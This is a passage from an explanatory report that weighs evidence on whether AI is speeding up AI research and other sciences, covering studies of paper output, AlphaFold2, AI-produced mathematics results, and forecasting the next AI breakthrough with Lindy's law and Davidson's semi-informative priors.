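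Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it, and finds the length at which AI systems succeed half the time. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI systems take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. About 46 per cent of the growth in task length came from better methods, and the rest from more computing power.

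On these figures, the returns are 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold, but only 1.07 for efficiency. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with different values for each input. Efficiency improved fast enough in 56 per cent of the simulations, capability in 85 per cent, and both in 49 per cent. Progress accelerated without limit in 85 per cent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest growth in efficiency, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

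The 49 per cent figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and Tadepalli says it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out computation for experiments, so the true prospects could be worse. The estimate for capability may also be too optimistic because it assumes that the difficulty of a research task depends only on how long it takes. Some short tasks, such as deciding whether a surprising result is worth pursuing, may be very hard to automate. The model also assumes that AI systems never take over every task, so it can't show what would happen if they did.

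### What happened inside AI companies in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were doing a substantial part of the work at leading laboratories, but most of the evidence comes from companies that sell those systems. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Favaro and Wright, 2026) divided Anthropic's research on its models into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time it took. It found that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though people still supervised it.

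Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only totals, so outsiders can't check how it classified each task. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't mean research became 26 per cent faster. If tasks can't replace one another, handing 26 per cent of the work to AI could raise output by at most about 35 per cent, and supervising the AI would reduce the gain.

Anthropic's figures also provide a rough check on Tadepalli's model. They imply that the share of work led by people fell by about a quarter in six months. At the rate Tadepalli estimates from METR's tests, the share of tasks that only people can do would have fallen by about 70 per cent in the same period. Using Anthropic's figures instead would reduce the returns for capability from 3.45 to about 0.8, below the threshold. But six months is a short period, and companies may take time to hand over work that AI systems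 can already do, so the comparison mainly shows that the estimate for capability is less secure than its high value suggests.

Claude also wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its software in May 2026, according to *When AI builds itself*, by Favaro and Clark (2026). That share is weak evidence of the pace of research, because writing code is only part of research. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, who saw "some marketing" and many sincere beliefs in Anthropic's account of its productivity.

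In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI judged that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the direction. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which would suggest the newest models were not getting much better at this work.

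Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a more independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second AI model did about the same on one of the papers. Two papers are too few to give a success rate, but the results are direct evidence that an AI system can do the engineering for a research project without producing research that experts accept.

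Some of the disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. METR (2026) notes that some people use the term for any feedback from AI systems to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause runaway growth or to work without people. By the broad definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun. Whether the time between advances will keep shrinking depends on how strong the feedback is.

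Two METR researchers worked with seven other economists on a model that breaks this feedback into measurable parts. METR says the most uncertain part is how much a more capable AI system speeds up algorithmic progress. Shortages of data, computing power or experiments could end an acceleration. METR doesn't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It calls the model's estimates very loose and asks AI companies to publish more data to improve them.

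### Faster engineering and faster breakthroughs

Even with a reliable estimate of r, we might not be able to predict when the next breakthrough will come. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. An r based on those gains therefore mostly measures how fast researchers can improve existing methods. Small improvements could come far faster while new approaches kept arriving at the old rate.

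The estimate of 0.83 for chess combines the two kinds of progress. Stockfish's efficiency rose through frequent small updates, but it also jumped in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. We can't tell from the estimate whether a larger staff would have brought the neural networks sooner or only produced more small updates.

Engineering can also take up only part of the time before a breakthrough. Suppose a new approach takes five years, four for programming and experiments and one for people to choose questions and interpret results. If AI systems make the programming and experiments ten times as fast, the total drops to about a year and five months. A hundredfold speedup would save only about four more months, because the human work would still take a year.

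Faster engineering could also bring breakthroughs sooner by letting researchers test more ideas. In Kortum's model, where research is a search for records, a field whose trials increase by 22 per cent a year has an even chance of a new record within about three and a half years. If AI systems suddenly allowed ten times as many trials, the field would have an even chance within about six months. The wait would then lengthen as past trials accumulated, eventually returning to about three and a half years unless trials kept growing by more than 22 per cent a year.

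That calculation assumes that the extra trials are as promising as the old ones. If AI systems mainly test variations on current methods, they will use up the remaining improvements to those methods faster without making a new approach much more likely. If AI systems become better than people at choosing what to study, breakthroughs could speed up more than engineering. Tadepalli counts such judgement only as greater efficiency on a particular task, and so leaves out an explosion driven by AI systems that choose research directions better than the best people.

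## Are AI systems shortening the time between breakthroughs in other sciences?

It's too early to tell whether AI systems are shortening the time between breakthroughs in any other field. There is good evidence that scientists who use AI publish more papers, and AI systems have contributed to discoveries, most clearly in mathematics and the study of proteins. But scientists can publish more papers and make more discoveries without breakthroughs becoming more frequent, and breakthroughs are the hardest of the three to measure.

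### More papers per scientist

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reviews an analysis by Kusumegi and co-authors of 2.1 million preprints. Researchers who used language models posted 23.7 to 89.3 per cent more papers, depending on their field and background. The gains were largest in the social sciences and humanities and among non-native English speakers. This suggests that much of the increase came from faster writing, which produces more papers even if nobody discovers anything more.

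Castellacci and colleagues also say that novelty, disruption and breakthroughs have shown no similar gains. But the studies they cite date from 2011, 2020 and 2023, and the data in the latest, by Park and co-authors, end in 2010. These studies can show that breakthroughs did not increase as fast as papers before language models arrived, but not what has happened since.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of AI in the natural sciences, examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to recognise the use of AI from a paper's title and abstract. Compared with human experts, the model scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 means that it found every AI paper and flagged no others.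 It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total. Many of these papers used statistical methods much older than chatbots, and the count leaves out scientists who used AI without mentioning it in the abstract. The results therefore apply more to machine learning as a way to analyse data than to today's AI systems.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. But the two groups may have differed to begin with. A laboratory with more money, data and programmers can publish more and adopt AI sooner. Scientists who publish more also have more chances to use AI at least once. If every paper had a 0.75 per cent chance of using AI, a scientist with three papers would have a 2 per cent chance of at least one AI paper, and a scientist with thirty would have a 20 per cent chance. If one AI paper is enough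 to count a scientist as an adopter, adopters would look more productive even if AI had no effect on their output.

Hao and colleagues also compared scientists with similar early careers, and the advantage remained. This makes it less likely that adopters were simply better scientists from the start, but it doesn't rule out differences in funding or ambition that appeared later. Hao and colleagues accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Their figures on team size suggest a more modest gain. AI papers had about 5.6 authors on average, compared with 6.9 for other papers. If authors spent the same amount of time on each kind of paper, AI teams produced about 24 per cent more papers per person.

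### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a language model to place papers in an abstract space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. This distance was 4.63 per cent shorter for AI papers than for other papers. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 smaller fields. Hao and colleagues think the main reason is that scientists use AI where data are plentiful.

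This result compares papers that use AI with papers that don't, rather than science before and after AI. Fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, so those papers could cover a narrower range of topics without narrowing science as a whole. Science would narrow only if researchers gave up other topics to work on ones that suit AI, which the comparison doesn't test.

Hao and colleagues also found 22 per cent less engagement between scientists, meaning that papers citing the same AI paper cited one another less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They take this as a sign that scientists crowd around popular topics without building on each other's work. But it may also mean that AI methods are useful in many fields, since a cardiologist and a geologist who use the same technique have little reason to cite each other. The papers that cited an AI paper did cover a slightly wider range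 of subjects than those that cited a non-AI paper.

AI can also draw scientists towards neglected subjects. In July 2021, the makers of AlphaFold2, the improved version of AlphaFold, began publishing its predictions of protein structures. By 2022, their database held more than 200 million predicted structures, while laboratories had worked out about 130,000 in five decades. Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel prize for the system, has called this "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". Blekhman disputes this claim in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*.

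*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) measured what scientists did with AlphaFold2's predictions. About 8 per cent of the proteins studied already had a structure from experiments, so AlphaFold2 added little new information about them. For most of the others, it supplied the first structure. Papers on these unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to papers on the solved ones, and by 35 to 40 per cent by 2024. Papers on unsolved proteins were also more likely to cite AlphaFold, which supports the view that the predictions caused the shift.

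The effect is small compared with the thousandfold rise in available structures. Each solved protein had been the subject of 9 to 18 times as many papers as each unsolved one, which implies that the two groups had roughly equal numbers of papers in total. A 22 per cent relative rise would therefore lift the unsolved proteins' share of papers from about 50 to 55 per cent. Some of the added research may have replaced work on familiar proteins. Hill and Stein found no rise in early drug research on the unsolved proteins within three years, although those data were noisy.

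*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) estimates that AlphaFold2 raised the number of experimental structures by 41 per cent for proteins whose entire structure it could predict with confidence. Follow-up structures of proteins that laboratories had already solved rose by 64 per cent, but the number of first structures of unsolved proteins did not rise, and entirely new shapes became less common.

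The two studies are compatible, because a biologist can use a predicted structure to investigate what a neglected protein does without determining its structure in a laboratory. But Mohnen and Gans point out that future AI systems will be trained on the results of today's experiments. If laboratories determine the structures of fewer unusual proteins, those systems will have less data on the areas scientists know least about.

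### Could more papers slow science down?

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?* (2025), argue that AI may widen the gap between publication and progress. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they review, stayed constant or slowed. They think science already has so many papers that new ideas are easily overlooked, and that tools for producing papers faster would make this worse. They compare using such tools to adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is causing the queue.

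Their example of real progress is plate tectonics. Geologists once tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth, and they would not have discovered that continents move by writing more papers on cooling, however many they wrote. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread mistakes. They report that errors in the use of machine learning have affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Fabricated references are a newer problem. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of medical papers that found one fabricated reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, up from one for every 2,828 in 2023.

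However, progress can speed up even as the gap between papers and progress widens. If AI doubled the number of papers in a field but raised the number of breakthroughs by only a tenth, the gap would widen, yet a ten-year interval between breakthroughs would shrink to about nine years. AI would slow science down only if the harm from the extra papers outweighed the benefit of the extra discoveries.

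Even Chu and Evans, whose work is the main evidence that crowding holds back new ideas, found that larger fields had more highly disruptive papers, though these made up a much smaller share of the total. But those fields had grown by adding researchers, and if AI mainly helps people write faster, the extra papers may contain fewer new ideas. AI could also speed up the checking of papers. Narayanan and Kapoor mention projects that use AI to find errors in published papers, and they are developing tests for AI systems that try to reproduce results.

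### Will AI make researchers bolder?

The effect on breakthroughs also depends on which projects people choose once AI makes research cheaper. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models companies that innovate by combining existing ideas. Combining ideas from distant fields is less likely to work than combining similar ones, but brings a larger advance when it does. The model shows how the companies' choices change as AI systems do a larger share of the research tasks.

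AI makes all combinations easier to find, especially distant ones, which encourages bolder projects. But it also helps competitors, and an innovator in the model earns monopoly profits only until someone produces the next innovation. With future profits discounted at 5 per cent a year, a monopoly expected to last ten years is worth 6.7 years of profit, while one expected to last two years is worth only 1.8. The threat of being replaced reduces the value of distant combinations most, because they open up more opportunities for rivals. If they didn't open up more opportunities, more AI would always favour bolder work in the model.

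In the main simulation, companies choose bolder projects until AI does about 80 per cent of the tasks, and then become more cautious. Under different assumptions, this shift comes at about 25 per cent. Technological growth speeds up until AI does about 70 per cent of the tasks, because small innovations come more often, and then slows. The time between innovations can therefore shrink while breakthroughs of a given size become rarer. Bazzichi and colleagues chose the simulation's numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data, so these percentages aren't forecasts.

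The economist Joshua Gans reached nearly the opposite result in two models published in 2025, which Bazzichi and colleagues summarise. In his models, AI fills gaps between things people already know. Limited or moderate AI makes work in familiar areas easier, so scientists do more of it, and only highly capable AI leads them to explore unfamiliar ones. His results are compatible with those of Bazzichi and colleagues, because he varies how capable AI is, while they vary how much of the work it does and include the competition that follows. The laboratory response to AlphaFold2 fits Gans's account of moderate AI, but one tool can't show what scientists would do with a more capable one.

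### AI-made results in mathematics

The clearest discoveries by AI systems have come in mathematics, though an early claim was mistaken. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, whose website lists these problems, replied that GPT-5 had only found published solutions, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

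In May 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of an Erdős conjecture that was still open, about how many pairs among a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried to disprove it himself, was impressed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published that summer, said that other researchers were already building on the disproof. This would suggest a breakthrough rather than an isolated answer, but the claim comes from OpenAI itself.

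OpenAI said each of the ten new results cost less than $2,000 in computing. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent as much on without finding a solution. If nine attempts in ten failed, each solution would cost up to $20,000 once the failures were included. Experts who read the proofs told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said there had been no progress on the main problems for at least a decade.

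OpenAI released far more results on 6 October 2026, and this time it gave the number of attempts. It had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts, which it sorted into 372 groups of related results, or about one group for every eleven problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that some of the best-known results, including one on the Riemann zeta function, didn't follow the standard procedure. The average may therefore be a poor guide to how much computing those results took.

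OpenAI translated many of the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. A Lean check doesn't establish whether the translated statement is the one mathematicians care about, or whether the result is new or important. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the results. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Since outside checking had barely begun, these corrections are weak evidence of how many results are wrong.

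Some manuscripts may be hard to use even if they are right, because a proof that nobody can follow gives other people little to build on, even if it settles a question. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

Even if most of the results are correct, breakthroughs in mathematics may not keep arriving at this pace. People had accumulated these problems over decades, and the model went through them all at once. It may have solved the ones that suited it best, leaving the harder ones. Many breakthroughs in mathematics also come from new questions and theories, which a test built on existing problems can't measure.

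Competition with AI could also make mathematicians more secretive. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that its model took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which the company denies. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician whom Willison quotes, warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. If people stop sharing promising ideas as a result, answers may come faster, but new lines of research may develop more slowly.

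### Why experiments take longer

Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that AI's progress in mathematics could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. But a mathematical proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can check many of its steps in hours. To see a protein's structure, a biologist must copy its gene, make cells produce the protein, purify it and examine it with X-rays or an electron microscope. Mohnen and Gans report that this can take months or years and cost $100,000 to $300,000. Even in a large American programme designed to do it efficiently, fewer than 3 per cent of the chosen proteins ended up with a published structure.

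AlphaFold2 lets scientists skip these steps for many proteins, but only because it could learn from structures that laboratories had spent decades determining. Most scientific questions have no comparable data. Some discoveries also require instruments that reach new conditions, as Rescher argued, and AI systems can't analyse those measurements until the instruments exist.

However, slow experiments don't necessarily keep breakthroughs far apart. Suppose drug trials take eight years, and AI doubles the number of good drugs that enter them each year. Successful drugs would arrive at the same rate for the first eight years, then twice as often. This requires enough patients, doctors and money to run twice as many trials, and projects that can run side by side. If each breakthrough depends on the results of the last, they will still be at least eight years apart. Because trials take years, the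 lack of new drugs from AlphaFold2 so far is weak evidence about its eventual effect.

AI can also help scientists choose better experiments. If a laboratory tries to solve ten proteins a year and 3 per cent of attempts succeed, it solves one about every 40 months. If AI raised the success rate to 6 per cent, the average wait would halve, even if each attempt took as long as before. Robots could also increase the number of attempts. Hao and colleagues note that automated laboratories run by ChatGPT have already helped some chemists do more experiments.

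Mathematics may soon have its own backlog. Experts usually need months or years to check a major proof, so if AI systems keep producing hundreds at a time, the pace of breakthroughs will depend on how quickly people can understand the proofs.

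## How should a forecaster use the record of past intervals?

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 wants to know when researchers will make another AI advance as large as the transformer, and judges that nothing in the nine years since has equalled it. With so few past intervals, the answer depends mostly on what the forecaster assumes about the rate of breakthroughs. Reasonable-looking assumptions give median waits from about three years to almost thirty.

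### Lindy's law

Lindy's law says that something which has lasted a given time should be expected to last about as long again. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gave this idea an exact form by assuming that the present is a random moment in the whole interval. Let t be the years already waited and x the years still to come. The share of the interval that has passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The wait ends within x years if that share is at least t/(t + x), and the chance of this is 1 − t/(t + x), or

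x / (x + t)

For an advance as large as the transformer, t is nine, so the chance of another reaches one quarter after three years, because 3/(3 + 9) is a quarter, and one half after nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, t is 16, so the 25th percentile is a little over five years and the median is 16. Alexander gives these figures in Astral Codex Ten. He warns that halving the median doesn't give the 25th percentile, because the distribution has a heavy tail. The tail also makes long waits likely. The chance of another transformer-sized advance reaches three quarters only after 27 years, and nine tenths after 81.

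The formula uses no information except the time already waited. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. Lindy's law predicts that it will stand for about another month, but most buildings last much longer. Similarly, a week after the transformer appeared, the law would have given an even chance of an equally large advance within the following week. The problem matters less once the wait is much longer than anyone first expected, but nine years is not obviously long for an advance of this size.

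### A constant rate

A forecaster can also estimate the rate from the record. On Alexander's list, the transformer came seven years after deep learning. If such advances arrive at random, at an average of one every seven years, the chance of one within x years is 1 − e^(−x/7). The median wait is then 4.9 years and the 25th percentile is 2.0 years. The nine years already waited don't change these figures. A wait that long is also not very surprising, since 28 per cent of gaps would be longer.

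These shorter figures rest on a single interval. Even if the rate is constant, one seven-year gap is compatible at 95 per cent confidence with an average gap of anywhere from about two years to about 280 years. The calculation also leaves out the years from 2017 to 2026. Including them gives one new advance in the 16 years since 2010, which suggests a rate of one every 16 years and a median wait of 11 years.

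Lindy's law doesn't always predict a longer wait than a constant rate does. The landmark before deep learning on Alexander's list is the network with several layers, 43 years earlier. A constant rate of one landmark every 43 years gives a median wait of 30 years for the next advance on the scale of deep learning, with a 25th percentile of 12 years. Lindy's law gives a median of 16 years and a 25th percentile of five.

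With a known constant rate, the forecast of the remaining wait stays the same however long nothing happens, while under Lindy's law each empty year adds a year to the median remaining wait. Some forecasters instead treat the gaps as roughly regular, so that an advance can be overdue. In 2022, five years after the transformer, some of them thought the next shift was about due. Lindy's law would have given a 44 per cent chance of one by 2026. None came, which is stronger evidence against regular spacing than against Lindy's law.

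### Counting effort instead of years

Both methods measure the wait in calendar years, although far more people work on AI now than in 2017. Davidson's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy gives a way to measure it in research effort. He wanted to estimate the chance of AGI by 2036 using only the effort that had gone into AI, the record of similar projects, and the fact that nobody had yet succeeded.

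Davidson treats research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures and no successes is 1/(n + 2). Counting each year since AI was founded in 1956 as a trial gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the first year after 2019 and a 20 per cent chance over the whole period to 2036. But in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year and 91 per cent within the first ten.

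He therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance that the first trial succeeds, written 1/N. The forecaster also chooses a number of "virtual successes", which determines how firmly to hold that first estimate as failures accumulate. With one virtual success, the chance for the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n). Davidson illustrates this with a traveller who sees ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If she began by thinking that rain was as likely as not, her estimate for the next day falls from 1/2 to 1/12. If she began at 1/50, it falls only to 1/60. The chance of at least one success in the next x trials is

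x / (x + n + N − 1)

This is Gott's formula with N − 1 extra trials added to the wait, to represent what the forecaster believed before the wait began.

The number of virtual successes is a matter of judgement. If the first estimate is 1/100, a hundred failures reduce it to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson prefers a value between a half and one. The estimate falls faster with a half than with one. Under Lindy's law, using a half instead of one raises the median wait for a transformer-sized advance from nine years to 27, and the 25th percentile from three years to seven.

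Davidson prefers to measure research effort by counting each 1 per cent rise in cumulative researcher-years as a trial. He derives this measure from the idea production function and the assumption that every 1 per cent improvement in AI technology is equally likely to produce AGI. Each doubling of cumulative effort then has the same chance of success, much as in Rescher's law, and there are more trials each year in a faster-growing field.

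To set the first-trial probability, Tom Davidson assumes that a field growing by 4.3 per cent a year, the average for American research, should get the same forecast as if each calendar year were a trial. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4 per cent when he counted calendar years. It rose to 8 per cent if AI research grew by 11 per cent a year, his preferred figure from data up to 2019, and to 11 per cent if it grew by 21 per cent a year.

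The method also applies to the transformer question, with a different starting estimate. Suppose a forecaster in 2017 would have given an ordinary field, growing by 4.3 per cent a year, an even chance of such an advance within 20 years. The table shows the forecast from 2026 for different growth rates of cumulative AI research, assuming each rate has held since 2017 and continues.

| Growth in AI research | Trials per year, relative to an ordinary field | 25% chance within | Even chance within |
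|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% a year | 1.0 | 9.7 years | 29 years |
| 11% a year | 2.5 | 5.7 years | 17 years |
| 22% a year | 4.7 | 4.4 years | 13 years |

With one virtual success, faster growth shortens the median wait, but no steady growth rate brings it below nine years. A faster-growing field will have more trials in the next nine years, but it also had more failed trials in the last nine. Growth shortens the wait only by making the starting estimate matter less, and as that estimate becomes negligible, the median approaches the one from Lindy's law.

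The wait looks much shorter if every researcher-year counts equally, no matter how many came before it. If research effort grows 22 per cent a year, researchers will do as much work in the next three years as in the previous nine, so Gott's formula gives a median wait of three years. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the forum version of Davidson's report, makes a similar argument about people who forecast AI. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them live in the last doubling period, so a typical forecaster should expect AGI soon.

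Davidson rejects this way of counting research effort because it ignores the fact that discoveries get harder. Oddly, it also implies that if a field grew exponentially for a thousand years without success, a forecaster would be as confident as ever of success in the following year.

### Is Lindy's law an upper bound?

Alexander calls Lindy's law a "useful upper bound" because he expects growth in research effort to bring the next paradigm sooner than the law predicts. He can't mean a strict limit, since the law itself gives a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 27 years.

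If each doubling of effort carries the same chance of success, growth supports this only if it speeds up, however fast it already is. The next table leaves out the starting estimate, so that steady growth gives exactly Lindy's figures, and assumes research effort grew by 22 per cent a year until 2026.

| Growth in research effort after 2026 | 25% chance within | Even chance within | 75% chance within |
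|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 44% a year | 2.5 years | 6.4 years | 16 years |
| Stays at 22% | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Falls to 13% | 3.3 years | 11.5 years | 40 years |
| Stops | 4.1 years | 25 years | About 1,100 years |

The 25th percentile changes little, because the large staff already at work can do a great deal in three or four years. A slowdown in hiring would therefore do little to weaken Alexander's claim that there is a 25 per cent chance of a new paradigm within about three years, if the rest of his argument is right. It would affect the median much more. Attendance at the NeurIPS conference has grown more slowly since 2019, which is evidence for the third row. Research by AI systems could make the first row correct, but only if it helps to find new approaches as well as to improve the present one.

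If growth stops, the tail becomes extremely long, because each further doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as long as the last. Davidson calculates that if the number of researchers grows by 4.3 per cent a year until 2100 and then stays fixed, his forecast leaves a 41 per cent chance that nobody will have developed AGI after more than a million years of research.

Crowding into one approach could have the same effect even while the field grows, because only work that might produce a new approach counts as a trial. Alexander thinks the leading laboratories are avoiding new paradigms for now. If the newcomers all work on language models and the number of people exploring alternatives stays level, the last row of the table describes the search best, which would weaken his argument from the growing workforce.

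There may also be no comparable advance left to find. Suppose a forecaster in 2017 gave this a 10 per cent chance, and otherwise expected one such advance every seven years on average. After nine years without one, the chance that none remains would rise to 29 per cent, so the chance of ever seeing another would be 71 per cent. The median remaining wait would be 8.5 years, compared with 4.9 if another advance were certain to come. In his central estimate, Davidson similarly starts with a 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible.

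### Several breakthroughs, or none

A forecast of the next breakthrough is a forecast of AGI only if AGI needs exactly one more. If it needs two, and the second depends on the first, AGI is much less likely in the near term. Under Lindy's law, if one unknown rate governs all such advances, the chance of two within a given time is the square of the chance of one. The middle columns of the table use this rule, and the last column uses a constant rate of one advance every seven years.

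| Advances needed | 25% chance within (Lindy) | Even chance within (Lindy) | Chance within five years (constant rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 years | 9 years | 51% |
| Two | 9 years | 22 years | 16% |
| Three | 15 years | 35 years | 4% |

The forecast depends heavily on whether the forecaster knows how many advances remain. Davidson found that treating AGI as two requirements raised his estimate for 2036 slightly, from 4.2 to 5.4 per cent. He kept the chance of success in the first hundred years fixed, so a lower chance in the early years meant a higher one later. He also assumed only that at least one requirement was still unmet. When he applied Laplace's rule and assumed that two independent requirements remained, the chance of AGI by 2036 fell from 20 per cent to 4 per cent. With three, it fell below 1 per cent. A sceptic who thinks AGI needs several new ideas must therefore argue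 that researchers still lack most of them.

A new idea also takes time to develop. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product based on it. Alexander replies that companies spent most of that time building larger systems, and that they could now give a new method enough computing power very quickly. If development still took two years, his three-year figure would become five years.

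If larger versions of existing systems are enough for AGI, none of these waiting times matters. Suppose a forecaster who is unsure gives a 40 per cent chance that existing methods are enough, 40 per cent that one more breakthrough is needed, and 20 per cent that two are. Under Lindy's law, the combined chance that researchers have all the necessary ideas is 40 per cent now, 51 per cent in three years and 65 per cent in nine. Most of the near-term probability comes from the case in which no breakthrough is needed, so her view of whether existing methods are enough matters more than her choice of formula.

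Alexander argues that past intervals may be a poor guide even if a new paradigm is needed. He expects that if scaling stops working, laboratories will spend a few months trying the proposals they already have, and progress will then resume at its old rate. If he is right, the last interval was long because nobody needed a new paradigm, so its length is weak evidence of how long it would take to find one.

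### Which past intervals are comparable?

The seven-year interval comes from a list of AI breakthroughs compiled in hindsight, and other lists give different intervals. If reasoning models count as a breakthrough equal to the transformer, the latest breakthrough dates from 2024, and Lindy's law gives a median wait of two years for the next one instead of nine.

People may also take time to notice a large advance. If that takes three years, the forecaster can be sure only that there was no advance as large as the transformer between 2017 and 2023. Gott's formula, applied from 2023, then gives a one-in-three chance that the next such advance has already happened.

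A forecaster could look outside AI for more examples. Davidson lists 11 goals that fields of science and engineering eventually achieved, with a median time of 75 years. He also cites a study by AI Impacts, a research group, which found that a notable unsolved conjecture in mathematics has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any year. These examples are better comparisons for AGI than for the transformer, because mathematicians working on a conjecture need one particular result, while AI researchers could produce an advance as large as the transformer in many ways. The list of goals also includes only successes. Davidson tries to correct for this, and considers all his comparisons fairly weak.

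The choice of comparisons matters because so few observations can correct it. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, explains Davidson's method in *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) and calls this choice one of the most important parts of the framework. A commenter on a copy posted on the forum LessWrong objects that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial", let alone give it a sensible probability. Davidson can avoid part of this difficulty by choosing the chance of success over, say, 20 years and dividing it among trials of any length. The forecaster must still decide when serious research began and which projects resemble it, so reporting results for several reference classes is safer than relying on one.

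### What should change the forecast?

Waiting for more evidence is a slow way to choose between the formulas. The chance that no transformer-sized advance arrives by 2033 is 37 per cent under a constant rate of one every seven years and 56 per cent under Lindy's law, so seeing none by then would barely help to decide between them. The chances of seeing none by 2046 are 6 and 31 per cent, so a wait that long would make the constant rate much less plausible.

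Forecasters could learn more, and sooner, from changes in research effort. Middling advances are common enough to count. If they slow down when hiring slows sharply, forecasters should measure time in research effort rather than years. If the advances continue at the old pace, calendar time is the better guide. Forecasters should measure effort by the people and computing power devoted to new approaches, since a boom in work on language models may not increase either.

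If laboratories begin to adopt new training methods or network designs that AI systems proposed, and these work on the largest models, the forecaster also has reason to expect faster growth in effective effort and a shorter wait than Lindy's law predicts. The case for a shorter wait is weaker if AI systems only write code and run experiments faster.

The most informative event would be a clear failure of scaling, in which much larger models stopped being much better. Until then, continued improvement should make the forecaster more confident that no new paradigm is needed. A failure would make Alexander's prediction easy to test. If researchers found a working replacement within months, the old intervals would have been a poor guide to how fast they can find one when they need it. If a year or two passed and none of the existing proposals worked, the forecaster should give the longer estimates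 more weight.
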